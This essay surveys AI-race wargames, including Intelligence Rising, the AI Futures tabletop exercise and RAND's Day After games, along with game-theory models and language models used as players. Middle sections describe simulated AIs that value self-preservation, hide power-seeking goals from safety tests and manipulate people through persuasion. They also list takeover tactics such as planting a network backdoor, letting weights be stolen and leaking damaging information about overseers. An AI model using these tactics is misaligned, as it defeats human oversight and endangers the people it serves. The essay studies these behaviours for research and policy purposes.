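*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, gives two reasons to doubt that the losing side could enforce the guarantee by threatening the winner's data centres. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack. Nuclear weapons might still deter the winner from invading, as Fearon argues, but they wouldn't force it to share the benefits of its AI.

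A facilitator can test guarantees by playing two more rounds after a safe deployment. In these rounds, the winner chooses whether to keep each promise, and the losing side can use any protections it negotiated. The players should know about these rounds from the start, because a team may bargain harder over the details if it expects to keep playing after the other side wins.

### How American elections break agreements

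The facilitator decides each American election with a dice roll that takes account of conditions in the game, such as unrest over unemployment, the state of the economy and foreign attempts to interfere. After a change of party, the new president often abandons the previous strategy in the next turn.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive. Other states could no longer rely on existing agreements, and these games tended to end badly. The disruption could be worse late in the game if AI had become a major political issue. How disruptive the change was depended largely on how players portrayed the new president, so the pattern partly reflects what they expected of a Republican.

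Even a moderate risk that an election will end an agreement adds up over several elections. Suppose the presidency changes party half the time, and a president from the other party drops the agreement half the time. Each election then has a 25% chance of ending it. An agreement that has to last through two elections has a 44% chance of breaking, even if no team cheats.

The facilitators describe China as more stable and predictable than the United States. The rules contribute to this, since only the American team has elections. A facilitator who wants to treat the two governments alike could add a roll for a change of leadership or policy in China.

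In March 2025, two months into President Trump's second term, Gruetzemacher told Axios that the game's sensitivity to changes of power in the United States was "exactly what we're seeing right now", and that prospects for developing AI responsibly were not looking good. But he added that safety can sometimes remain a priority if a government includes it in a broad definition of national security. He gave Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute as a possible example, though he said it remained to be seen what would come of the change.

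The American team can use the same approach in the game by presenting a treaty as protection against theft or attack, which a new president may also want. The facilitator could also require a new president to use one of the two actions to withdraw from a treaty, so that leaving would mean giving up something else.

### When does cooperation pay?

Two RAND publications use game theory to examine when the United States and China would have good reason to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In Root's version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage.

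Root then makes the model more realistic by adding several possibilities: AGI might suddenly provide "wonder weapons" that upset the balance of power, the two countries might face the same choice repeatedly, and either might strike first. Each makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of AGI, or AI that doesn't pursue the goals its developers intended. These dangers could give both countries a reason to work together to stop AGI from spreading.

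Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use a simpler model to work out how large the danger has to be. Two countries each choose whether to hold back or accelerate. Exactly one develops AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of developing AGI. If only one holds back, its chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both face an expected loss of *c*.

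A country that accelerates while its rival holds back therefore gains:

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.25. The advantage from accelerating is 1.5 before subtracting the shared cost:

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* = 1 | Payoffs if *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 7 each | 7 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7.5 for that country, 4.5 for the other | 6.5 for that country, 3.5 for the other |
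| Both accelerate | 6 each | 5 each |

When the cost is 1, each country does better to accelerate regardless of what its rival does, so both end up with 6 instead of the 7 they would get if both held back. When the cost is 2, each country does better to match what it expects its rival to do. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, because mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

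Even with the higher cost, a country in this example should hold back only if it is more than 75% confident that its rival will too. In general, its confidence has to exceed (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) / *c*. Verification can provide that confidence. But if a country would gain by accelerating even when it knows its rival is holding back, the agreement also needs a penalty for breaking it or a larger reward for complying.

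A guarantee of independence could provide the reward by increasing *B*. If *B* rises from 4 to 7 while the cost stays at 1, the advantage of accelerating falls from 1.5 to 0.75. Restraint then becomes stable even though AGI is no more dangerous than before. This works only if both countries believe the guarantee.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the real race is already closer to the second column. They call it a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the better choice for a country that can trust its rival. They start from the reasons for racing, which are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both are true, a race could provoke a great-power war, increase the risk of losing control of the AI, and undermine liberal democracy.

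RAND's Two Moonshots exercise offers some evidence that people respond to these risks as the models suggest. Across six sessions, Predd and colleagues found that participants who stressed safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Those more worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. But the exercise had no Chinese team, so it didn't show whether China would accept such an offer.

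Repeated decisions make the competition worse in Root's model, but Abraham and colleagues find that they can support cooperation when nobody knows which round will be the last and the countries care enough about future rewards. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat works only if each country can detect the other's cheating, which secret research makes difficult in Intelligence Rising.

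If both countries know which round is last, they both cheat in it because nobody can punish them afterwards. Expecting that, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who know that their session will end after six rounds face a similar problem, which a facilitator can reduce by not announcing the number of rounds.

The arrival of AGI also ends the game, so its likelihood affects cooperation. Suppose again that *c* is 1, and that in each round without AGI a country gains 0.1 more by holding back than by accelerating alone. If each country must commit to one strategy, restraint is stable only if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below one in six. This fits the finding that early talks do better than late ones, although the model keeps the chance constant, whereas in the game RTAI gets closer every turn.

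Restraint is probably less attractive in Intelligence Rising than in the model, since new technologies bring bonuses long before RTAI. Several teams can also finish together, whereas the model has exactly one winner. A facilitator could make restraint more attractive by giving every team that keeps an agreement an extra budget point each turn.

### What a facilitator can vary

Few games produce a treaty, so facilitators who wait for one will learn very little about how treaties break. They can learn faster by starting some sessions in turn three with a treaty already in force and observing whether the teams keep it, though players may feel less committed to a treaty they didn't negotiate.

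Three conditions are worth changing, one at a time:

| Condition | Versions to compare | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| When talks open | Turn two, or once a team reaches the third level | Whether the governments sign a treaty, and whether it lasts |
| Quality of verification | A 10%, 40% or 80% chance per turn of catching a defector | How many parties try to cheat, including those that fail |
| Secrecy of defection | The facilitator announces defections at the end of the turn, or reveals them only after the game | Whether other teams retaliate, renegotiate or cheat too |

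Comparing early and late talks requires sessions that start at the beginning, without a treaty. To encourage early talks, the facilitator can give each government an extra action in turn two that it may use only for diplomacy.

To test verification, the facilitator should set the chance of detection instead of basing it on the players' efforts. Groups that trust each other may also design better inspections, which would make it hard to tell whether trust or inspection kept the treaty in place. Before they decide, the players need to know the chance of detection and what will happen to a team that gets caught.

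Announcing defections lets other teams punish them, but it could also cause a treaty to collapse after one minor violation. The facilitator can guard against this by giving the parties five minutes to respond before the next turn. A team might admit the violation and accept tighter inspections, which would be better than the conflict that often follows a broken agreement in the endgame.

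## Changing the format: an AI player, or only one government

In Intelligence Rising, people play both rival governments, but nobody plays the AI. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one player plays the AI. RAND's Day After games have no players for the rival government, so everyone advises the same side. Both changes affect what can happen in a session, including whether players can make or break an agreement.

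### A player for the AI

The original version of the AI Futures Project's exercise starts in April 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario. China has already stolen the weights of the American company's new AI and is running its own copy. The project starts the exercise there because it considers this the last point in its scenario it can predict with any confidence. It thought governments were unlikely to intervene much before then, and that no AI company was likely to have good enough security to keep China out.

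Theft and an ongoing race are therefore starting conditions of this exercise, whereas in Intelligence Rising players choose to steal. A facilitator who wants to find out whether players would start a race, or steal to keep up in one, needs to start the scenario earlier.

*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the announcement of a session in Montréal, describes a later version that begins in January 2028. By then a leading American company has an AI that works like a remote employee. It codes as well as the company's best engineers and matches human experts at a growing range of other tasks. The players represent the American government, China, the press and public, the AIs, and the leadership and safety team of a leading AI company. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when the result of a contested action is uncertain.

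Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and represents one to three months. A session of three to four hours fits six to eight turns and covers between six months and two years. A single round of Intelligence Rising can cover as much simulated time as this whole game. A company with a three-month lead is at least one turn ahead, which gives it time to use the lead for safety work and its rivals time to respond.

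AI abilities in the game follow a timetable, advancing at the pace forecast in AI 2027, according to Steven Adler, an AI researcher who wrote about a session in June 2025 in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*. Players don't have to manage research budgets and can spend their time on politics. But their decisions reveal less about how hard they would race, because the AI keeps improving unless somebody stops it.

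Most runs end with the development of superintelligence. In some, the governments pay so little attention that the leading company gains power over them. Every run has included cyberattacks, some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war. The cyberattacks are unsurprising because the game opens with a successful theft and an AI that can outperform human programmers. The wars are more informative because the opening doesn't require them, but the project doesn't report how many runs included them.

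The project drew on more than a dozen exercises when it wrote AI 2027, and the exercise now begins inside that scenario. If a session turns out like the scenario, this may only mean that both rest on the same assumptions.

### Playing something smarter than yourself

About a dozen people took part in the session that Adler describes. Their roles included the American president, a chief of staff and a single representative of everyone working on AI safety. Adler played the AI. He first rolled dice to determine its values, because the exercise assumes that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended.

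The roll produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Such an AI can cooperate honestly for most of a game, since the two aims may not conflict until somebody tries to shut it down or replace it.

The safety check in Intelligence Rising comes at the end, whereas the AI in the AI Futures exercise has its goals from the start. The other players have to discover those goals while they negotiate with the AI, depend on it and perhaps use it to build its successor.

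In another session, the AI wanted power but accepted some ethical limits. The American companies tested it only for flagrantly bad behaviour, which it would have avoided anyway, so the tests did not reveal its desire for power. One of the AI's goals was to follow its written specification, and the players used OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour as that specification. The AI put principles such as human rights first and its system prompt second. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions an AI gets from whoever runs it, so during a power struggle at an American company, it mattered who was physically at the computers and could write those instructions.

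The AI player also used persuasion. As the AIs improved, every important person needed an AI adviser, and the AIs exploited disagreements between people to advance their own goals. One player in this session concluded that persuasion can make even an obedient AI dangerous, because the people it influences may rewrite the AI's specification to suit its values, but was unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the game. A facilitator should decide before the game how persuasive the AI will be, perhaps by requiring a dice roll whenever it tries to change somebody's mind about a major decision. Otherwise the result may depend on how charming the AI's player is.

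Adler points out a more basic limit, which is that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than he could. After AI 2027 came out, a reader asked why the AI in the story hadn't tried any of three tactics:

- planting a backdoor in the company's network
- letting a competitor steal its weights
- leaking damaging information about the people who wanted to restrain it

The scenario's team replied that nobody had done this in the project's games, perhaps for lack of imagination. A tactic's absence from these games is therefore weak evidence that a real AI wouldn't use it.

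Giving all the AIs one player creates the opposite problem, because they can then coordinate perfectly. The player in the session with the power-seeking AI reduced this problem by having AIs with different instructions come into conflict. One critic of the session expected thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, since much of what an AI pursues comes from its instructions. But the five largest factions in the game controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power, and OpenAI's data centres ran about 20% of all AIs at the start and more than half at one point. A handful of AI factions was therefore a reasonable simplification in that game, though it would be a poor one for a world in which computing power is spread widely.

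### When the cautious government is American, and when it is Chinese

The power-seeking AI appeared in a variant called "Optimal China", in which China is highly competent, very worried about AI, and considers both a catastrophe caused by AI and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The other players act as they expect the real organisations would. China failed to get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

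In an earlier session, the American government was instead cautious and competent, and it led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

That session resembled Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for avoiding a catastrophe. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen et al., 2026) describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The world also deliberately enters a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which rivals could destroy each other's computing power.

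Tabletop exercises helped shape this plan. The session then gave the American team a president who wants a pause, which is the plan's most demanding condition. The session can suggest what such a president might achieve, but not how likely one is.

### Why China had less to bargain with

The difference between the two sessions makes sense if each government compares a deal with what it would get without one, which negotiators call its best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The United States had more computing power and international influence, so its alternative was to win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China's was probably to lose the race. In the session with the cautious American government, China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it.

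The following numbers are invented. Suppose the two governments divide a future worth 1, and a pause removes all risk of a takeover. If they race, the United States has a 90% chance of finishing first and China 10%. The cautious government believes a race has a 50% chance of ending in a takeover, which would leave both with nothing, while the other government ignores this risk.

| Cautious government | What the United States expects from racing | Largest share it would give China | What China expects from racing |
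|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 55% | 0.10 |
| China | 0.90 | 10% | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |

If only the United States is cautious, both governments gain from any deal that gives China between 10% and 55% of the future. If only China is cautious, the range is 5% to 10%. A Chinese government that refuses to accept American dominance would presumably want more than 10%, so the two sides can't agree.

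China's caution also weakens its bargaining position. The more it fears a race, the more it needs a deal, but its fear doesn't make going without a deal any worse for the United States. In the session, China put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power and could lead the United States in safety, but neither gave it anything to offer an American side that didn't care about takeover risk.

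Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, thinks China could have been bolder and pushed for a deal earlier. In the example, China gains leverage if it can make racing less attractive to the Americans. Suppose it credibly threatens to disrupt American data centres, which would cut the American chance of winning to 60% without improving China's own. The United States should then be willing to give China up to 40%. But the Americans might treat the threat as a reason to attack first.

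An earlier start would also help. The scenario begins about nine months before superintelligence, which leaves three to nine turns of one to three months each. In that time, China has to persuade other countries, make an offer and, if the United States refuses, find a way to apply pressure. A facilitator could begin a year earlier and see whether China does better.

Force alone did not rescue the humans. At one point, conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan more important, because each month's chip production there was larger relative to the computing power that remained. Suppose Taiwan adds 3 units of computing power a month to a world total of 100. If strikes destroy 60 units, a month of production rises from 3% of the total to 7.5%. An attack on data centres can therefore give both sides a new reason to fight over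 the chip plants. A new kind of AI that needed different chips could have the same effect.

These are only two sessions, and they may have differed in the AI's goals, which are set by a draw, as well as in the governments' attitudes. Anyone who repeats the comparison should give the AI the same goals in both games.

### A game about animals that turned into a game about war

Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, adapted the AI Futures exercise to test strategies for helping animals. It first ran the original game to learn how the exercise worked, then tried an animal-welfare scenario at a conference and revised that scenario for a session in Warsaw in September 2025. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement played four rounds in three hours at the Warsaw session. Their roles included governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative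 proteins, animal advocates, funders and the media.

The game opened in January 2029. China was introducing an AI system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had developed AGI.

Advocates campaigned against the Chinese system in several African regions, but consumers cared more about cheap and reliable food. The advocates had more success when vegan employees at a large AI company went on strike over its work for animal agriculture. But once AGI arrived, the company could replace the strikers, and the American government ordered it to fire them. Advanced AI can thus remove one of the few sources of power available to people outside governments and company leadership. Intelligence Rising has no separate players for employees, so this would probably not come up in its games.

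The rivalry between the United States and China meanwhile came to dominate the game. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports, and China sped up its own chip production and arranged to get components from the European Union. The rivalry outlasted a brief agreement to pause AI development, and China began stockpiling food for a possible war. By the last turn, countries were committing to blocs and showing signs of mobilising, though no world war had begun.

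All of the organisation's runs ended with the United States and China escalating towards war, even though the players had come to talk about animals. But the runs shared a design derived from the AI Futures exercise, and governments had the most powerful moves. An export ban takes effect as soon as a president orders it, while a public campaign may take years. The organisers said that next time they would make players direct more of their actions at animals and fewer at the AI race.

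That change would make sense for teaching advocacy, but it would make escalation less likely by design. Starting some games with friendly relations between the two countries, while leaving the players' actions unrestricted, would better test whether the format causes the drift towards war.

### Everyone on the same side

The purpose of RAND's Day After games is different: to show what a government would wish it had prepared. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that RAND expects American policy on AGI to develop mainly in response to crises, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain for governments to legislate for all of them in advance.

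Between ten and sixteen participants act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the group of senior officials that advises the president. They face a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. An expert briefs the group, which discusses its options and agrees on a recommendation. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the group reconsiders. Some sessions end with a question about what the government could have done beforehand.

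Notetakers record the questions on which the participants' decisions depended, the capabilities the participants wanted, and the plans they wished somebody had already written. The game takes two hours and requires no preparation, so it is easier to recruit busy officials and to repeat a scenario with several groups.

The rival government exists only in the script. In the Two Moonshots scenario, Predd and colleagues had China begin a $200 billion programme to develop AGI within 12 months. An American company then reported that it had crossed what it considered the threshold for AGI, and asked for government support. Participants disagreed about whether being first would give a country a lasting advantage, a technical judgement they had no good way to check. Those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures.

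The game can show what makes American advisers lean towards racing or towards an understanding with China. It can't produce a race, in which each side reacts to the other, or a treaty, which needs a second party.

### Who attacked?

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts services across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. The government doesn't know who is responsible. A week later, in the second turn, it learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

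RAND ran the scenario four times starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

In all four sessions, the response depended on whom the participants blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
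| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Necessary partner |

Participants thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to cooperate closely against a rogue AI. They also looked for steps that would be useful whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and disabling dangerous robots.

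An invented example shows why such steps are attractive. Suppose that a response aimed at the right attacker is worth 1. Retaliating against China when an AI was responsible is worth −3, because it could start a needless war. Protective steps are worth 0.4 in either case. If the chance that China did it is *p*, retaliation is the better choice only if:

*p* − 3 × (1 − *p*) > 0.4

This requires *p* to be above 0.85. A group that is 60% sure China is responsible should therefore protect its systems and keep investigating. Better attribution could prevent a war in this situation, but it could also encourage retaliation by raising an official's confidence from 60% to 90%.

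When participants were unsure whether more attacks were coming, however, they favoured more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. In the example, this amounts to lowering the value of protective steps. If that value falls to −1 because another attack would get through, retaliation becomes the better choice once *p* is above 0.5. A facilitator can therefore make a group more or less aggressive by changing what the briefing implies about the next attack.

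Once they knew an AI was responsible, participants in every session wanted to attack it, but they didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. The AI in the scenario never communicated, so they could only guess at its goals. A person playing the AI could have threatened them, made them an offer or tried to turn them against each other.

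Every group also considered international cooperation vital, including with China, and thought a back channel for discussing rogue AI would be useful if the two governments set it up before a crisis. They worried that China or another state might take advantage of the emergency. The game had no Chinese players, so we don't know whether the back channel would have worked or whether China would have exploited the emergency.

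The prepared second turn also limits the game. A group that recommends retaliating against China in the first turn learns a week later that it blamed the wrong attacker, but the script continues with the rogue AI, and no Chinese player strikes back. A facilitator could write another version of the second turn for groups that retaliated, in which China has responded and must now decide whether to cooperate anyway.

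Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenario with changes, such as letting participants identify the attacker quickly. Comparing these sessions with the first four would help show how much uncertainty about the attacker affects willingness to use force. The comparison is easier than it would be in a free-form game because the script gives each group nearly the same crisis.

### European cabinets and domestic crises

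RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila used the format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it.

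This gave the officials a conflict of interest. Restraining the company meant admitting a failure and harming a strategic asset, and the officials had to rely on the company's own assessment of the risks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards and published its weights. The government lost most of its influence over the problem, because pressure on the first company couldn't stop people from using the second model.

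The officials also disagreed about whether to share information on the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. They needed international cooperation, but negotiations were too slow for the crisis. This resembles the failure of late treaties in Intelligence Rising, although here the time pressure came from criminals and a widely available model rather than a race between governments.

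A scripted rival matters less when the crisis is mostly domestic. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption, held from April 2025 to May 2026. Players in nearly all of them warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. A second government wouldn't have added much to that discussion. By contrast, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring of how the technology spreads, biological surveillance and intelligence work among the capabilities proposed. At least some of these depend on what other countries are doing, and a script can only supply the designers' guess about that.

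### Matching the format to the question

The format determines which events players can cause and which ones the designers have to write in:

| Event | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures exercise | Day After games |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival government rejects or breaks a deal | Its players decide | Its players decide | The script has to include it |
| An AI hides its goals | The facilitator has to introduce it | The AI's player can do it from the first turn | The script has to include it |
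| A company uses a lead of a few months | A two-year round is too long to show it | The lead lasts for one or more turns | The script has to include it |
| Many advisers to one government disagree | Unlikely, with two or three players per team | Unlikely, with about a dozen players sharing all the roles | Common, with ten or more advisers |

The first two formats are therefore better for finding out how often a treaty survives, while a Day After game is better for finding out why officials might reject one.

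With enough players, a facilitator can combine the formats. One room of ten players advises the American president and another advises the Chinese leadership, and both face the robot attack without knowing who caused it. Each room may send one message per turn to the other. A separate player controls the AI and may forge one of those messages, so each government has to judge whether the messages are real as well as whether to trust the other government.

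## Choosing the players: people and language models

A game can unfold differently under the same rules depending on who plays it. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw this when engineers, policy specialists and students took the same roles. Researchers have also begun to use language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, instead of people in similar games.

### What players bring with them

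Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players with a technical background in AI often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or the market. If a facilitator assigns engineers to play the companies and policy specialists to play the governments, the companies will probably race and the governments will probably regulate, but it will be unclear whether the players' roles or their backgrounds were the cause. Mixing backgrounds within each team reduces this problem. To measure the effect of background, a facilitator can swap the two groups in half of the sessions.

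Knowledge of AI risk also affects what players talk about. In the first couple of turns, especially before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and turned to catastrophic risks later. Players in more recent games knew more when they arrived and focused on the harder problems of racing and coordination. In a six-turn game, a group that needs two turns to reach those problems has lost a third of its time for building trust. Some treaties may have failed because the players started late, even though a deal was possible.

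The facilitators think that the safety champions who appear in almost every game often help to bring about a safer ending. Recruitment could explain why champions are so common, since nearly all the groups included people who worked in AI or were training to. Suppose each of ten players has a 20% chance of being someone who would champion safety in any role. The chance of having at least one such player is then 89%. If each player's chance is only 5%, it falls to 40%, so a real cabinet or boardroom might easily have no champion. A short questionnaire before the game would show whether the champions are simply the players who were already most worried.

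Players' shared assumptions can also keep an outcome out of the game. Many objected to the idea that one company could become rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators think this objection may reflect a realistic view of markets or a failure of imagination, and they mention the East India Company's dominance in the 1700s as a precedent for such a company. If no player thinks an outcome is possible, its absence from the game is weak evidence that it is unlikely.

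### A careful China and an unfamiliar president

Players portrayed China as at least as serious about AI safety as the United States. When China won, the players had often reduced the safety risks as far as they could.

But most of the people playing Chinese officials were young Europeans and North Americans. They had to rely on what they had read about China, their assigned roles and their own opinions about AI. Someone who worries about AI and imagines the Chinese government as patient and centralised will play a careful China. The result is therefore evidence first of what these players believe about China. It is evidence about China itself only if there is some other reason to think they are right, such as the record of Chinese policy or the judgement of people who know how its officials make decisions. More games with similar players wouldn't help, because those players would probably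 make the same mistakes. The facilitators say it is unclear whether confident portrayals are more accurate.

American presidents pose a similar problem. After an election changes the party in power, the same players have to portray a new president with different aims. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American citizens weren't good at switching quickly from one party to the other. Some of the disruption after these elections may therefore come from the acting, since a player who doesn't understand the new president may simply reverse whatever the last one did.

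Players portray Republican presidents in widely different ways, and the facilitators think this reflects real uncertainty about what such a president would do. That is possible, but the portrayals would also vary if players were just guessing.

A facilitator can separate the effect of the player from the effect of the role by having the same people play China in one session and the United States in the next. If they fund safety equally in both, the choice probably reflects their own habits. If they fund it only as China, the role made the difference, though only as they imagine it. The facilitator could check their idea of the role by inviting people with experience of Chinese policymaking. If the game includes elections, the facilitator could seat a supporter of each party on the American team from the start and switch which of them plays the president when the party in power changes.

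### Does expertise change how people escalate?

Experiments with human players offer limited help on this. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) list players' backgrounds among the things that are hard to control in a wargame. They add that players' physical and mental states vary from day to day, and that games push people to act more than they would in reality.

Even large experiments can fail to detect such effects. Reddie and Goldblum's *Evidence of the unthinkable* introduced SIGNAL, an experimental wargame for measuring whether nuclear weapons designed for more limited effects make nuclear use more likely. An early analysis compared 210 games without these weapons with 216 in which both sides had them, in total about ten times as many games as the Intelligence Rising record. It found no statistically significant difference in nuclear use, and most of the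 players' demographic characteristics showed only slight, non-significant trends.

Another series of crisis games, about cyber operations and nuclear weapons, involved 115 groups at universities, military colleges and other institutions. In its second scenario, 25 of 27 all-male groups put nuclear forces on alert, compared with 10 of 14 mostly female groups. If the gender make-up of the groups didn't matter, a difference that large would still appear by chance about one time in six. Players' backgrounds may well affect escalation, but a facilitator with a few dozen games will detect only a very strong effect.

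### 214 experts and three early models

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in the same wargame. The 214 experts formed 48 teams and advised the American president during a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, they set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they chose a response after the weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now long out of date. A single model simulated each whole team, including its discussion.

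GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, meaning that the difference wasn't statistically significant. The same was true of GPT-4 for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a gap of up to roughly 18 percentage points could go undetected for an action that half the teams choose, so the agreement may be weaker than it appears.

Counting matches also treats every action as equally important. GPT-3.5 matched the experts most often, yet it became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when its briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) therefore measures the severity of each choice as well as exact agreement. It compares six newer models with MBA participants in four geopolitical simulations.

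The discussions were the least humanlike part of the simulations. The imaginary team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's actions. These models were therefore unsuitable for studying how players' backgrounds affect a game.

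### People and newer models in an AI race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models in a simple AI race and compared their play with 340 records of people playing the same game. In each round, two companies choose between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 and earns more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front then wins a prize of 100, but may lose everything it has earned. Its risk of losing everything is a fixed maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of its rounds that were unsafe. The company behind keeps its earnings.

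The rules strongly reward being slightly less safe than a rival. If a race lasts nine rounds and both companies always choose safely, they split the prize and get 59 each. If one company makes a single unsafe choice, it wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 even at the highest risk level, while its rival gets less than 9.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
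| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

A facilitator would conclude that racing is the norm after using only Gemini, but that restraint is the norm after using only Claude. GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but it doesn't play like a person. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of people's choices, while nothing predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well.

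People also varied much more. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. The human players showed all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

Unlike the models from 2024, GPT-5-nano responded strongly to a description of its character. When it was leading a race with three to five companies, it chose unsafely 6% of the time with a cautious persona and 63% of the time with a risk-taking one. Facilitators can now get some variety by describing characters, but they have to decide which characters are realistic.

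A model can also make legal moves without keeping track of what is happening in the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. Presenting the same game with a different story raised its share of unsafe choices from zero to as much as about a third. The newer models may do better, but Intelligence Rising has many more scores and technologies to track than this race does. Before trusting a model's play, a facilitator should ask it to report the state of the game after each turn and check the answers.

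### Four companies, each played by its own model

One simulation built in 2026 comes closer to Intelligence Rising. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's chat model plays DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year of game time. The models can exchange short messages, and each then picks up to two of seven actions without seeing the others' choices. They can, for example, buy computing power, invest money, build influence, lobby their government or weaken a competitor's reputation. The American and Chinese governments have resources and values but no players, and panels of language models judge the results.

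The designers ran dozens of three-year games. News of a breakthrough in alignment encouraged openness, while partial nationalisation encouraged companies to hoard resources. Games with more messages between the companies scored higher for the world as a whole. DeepSeek became more open and democratic than expected from its assigned values, which the designers couldn't fully explain. No company achieved a dominant win, which the designers defined as scoring twice as much as the runner-up.

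When asked about Intelligence Rising, the designers said they had seen similar behaviour, including power concentrating among the companies with the most computing resources, governments lagging behind, blocs forming along national lines, several winners and destabilising races.

Some of this resemblance comes from the rules. Each company's values are tied to those of its home country, which makes national blocs likely from the start, and governments without players can hardly take the initiative. The models may also have learned from published accounts of AI races, including those based on Intelligence Rising, so their agreement with it isn't independent confirmation. The most violent outcomes from Intelligence Rising couldn't recur, because the list of actions includes no theft or military attack, and the models always tell each other the truth about their actions.

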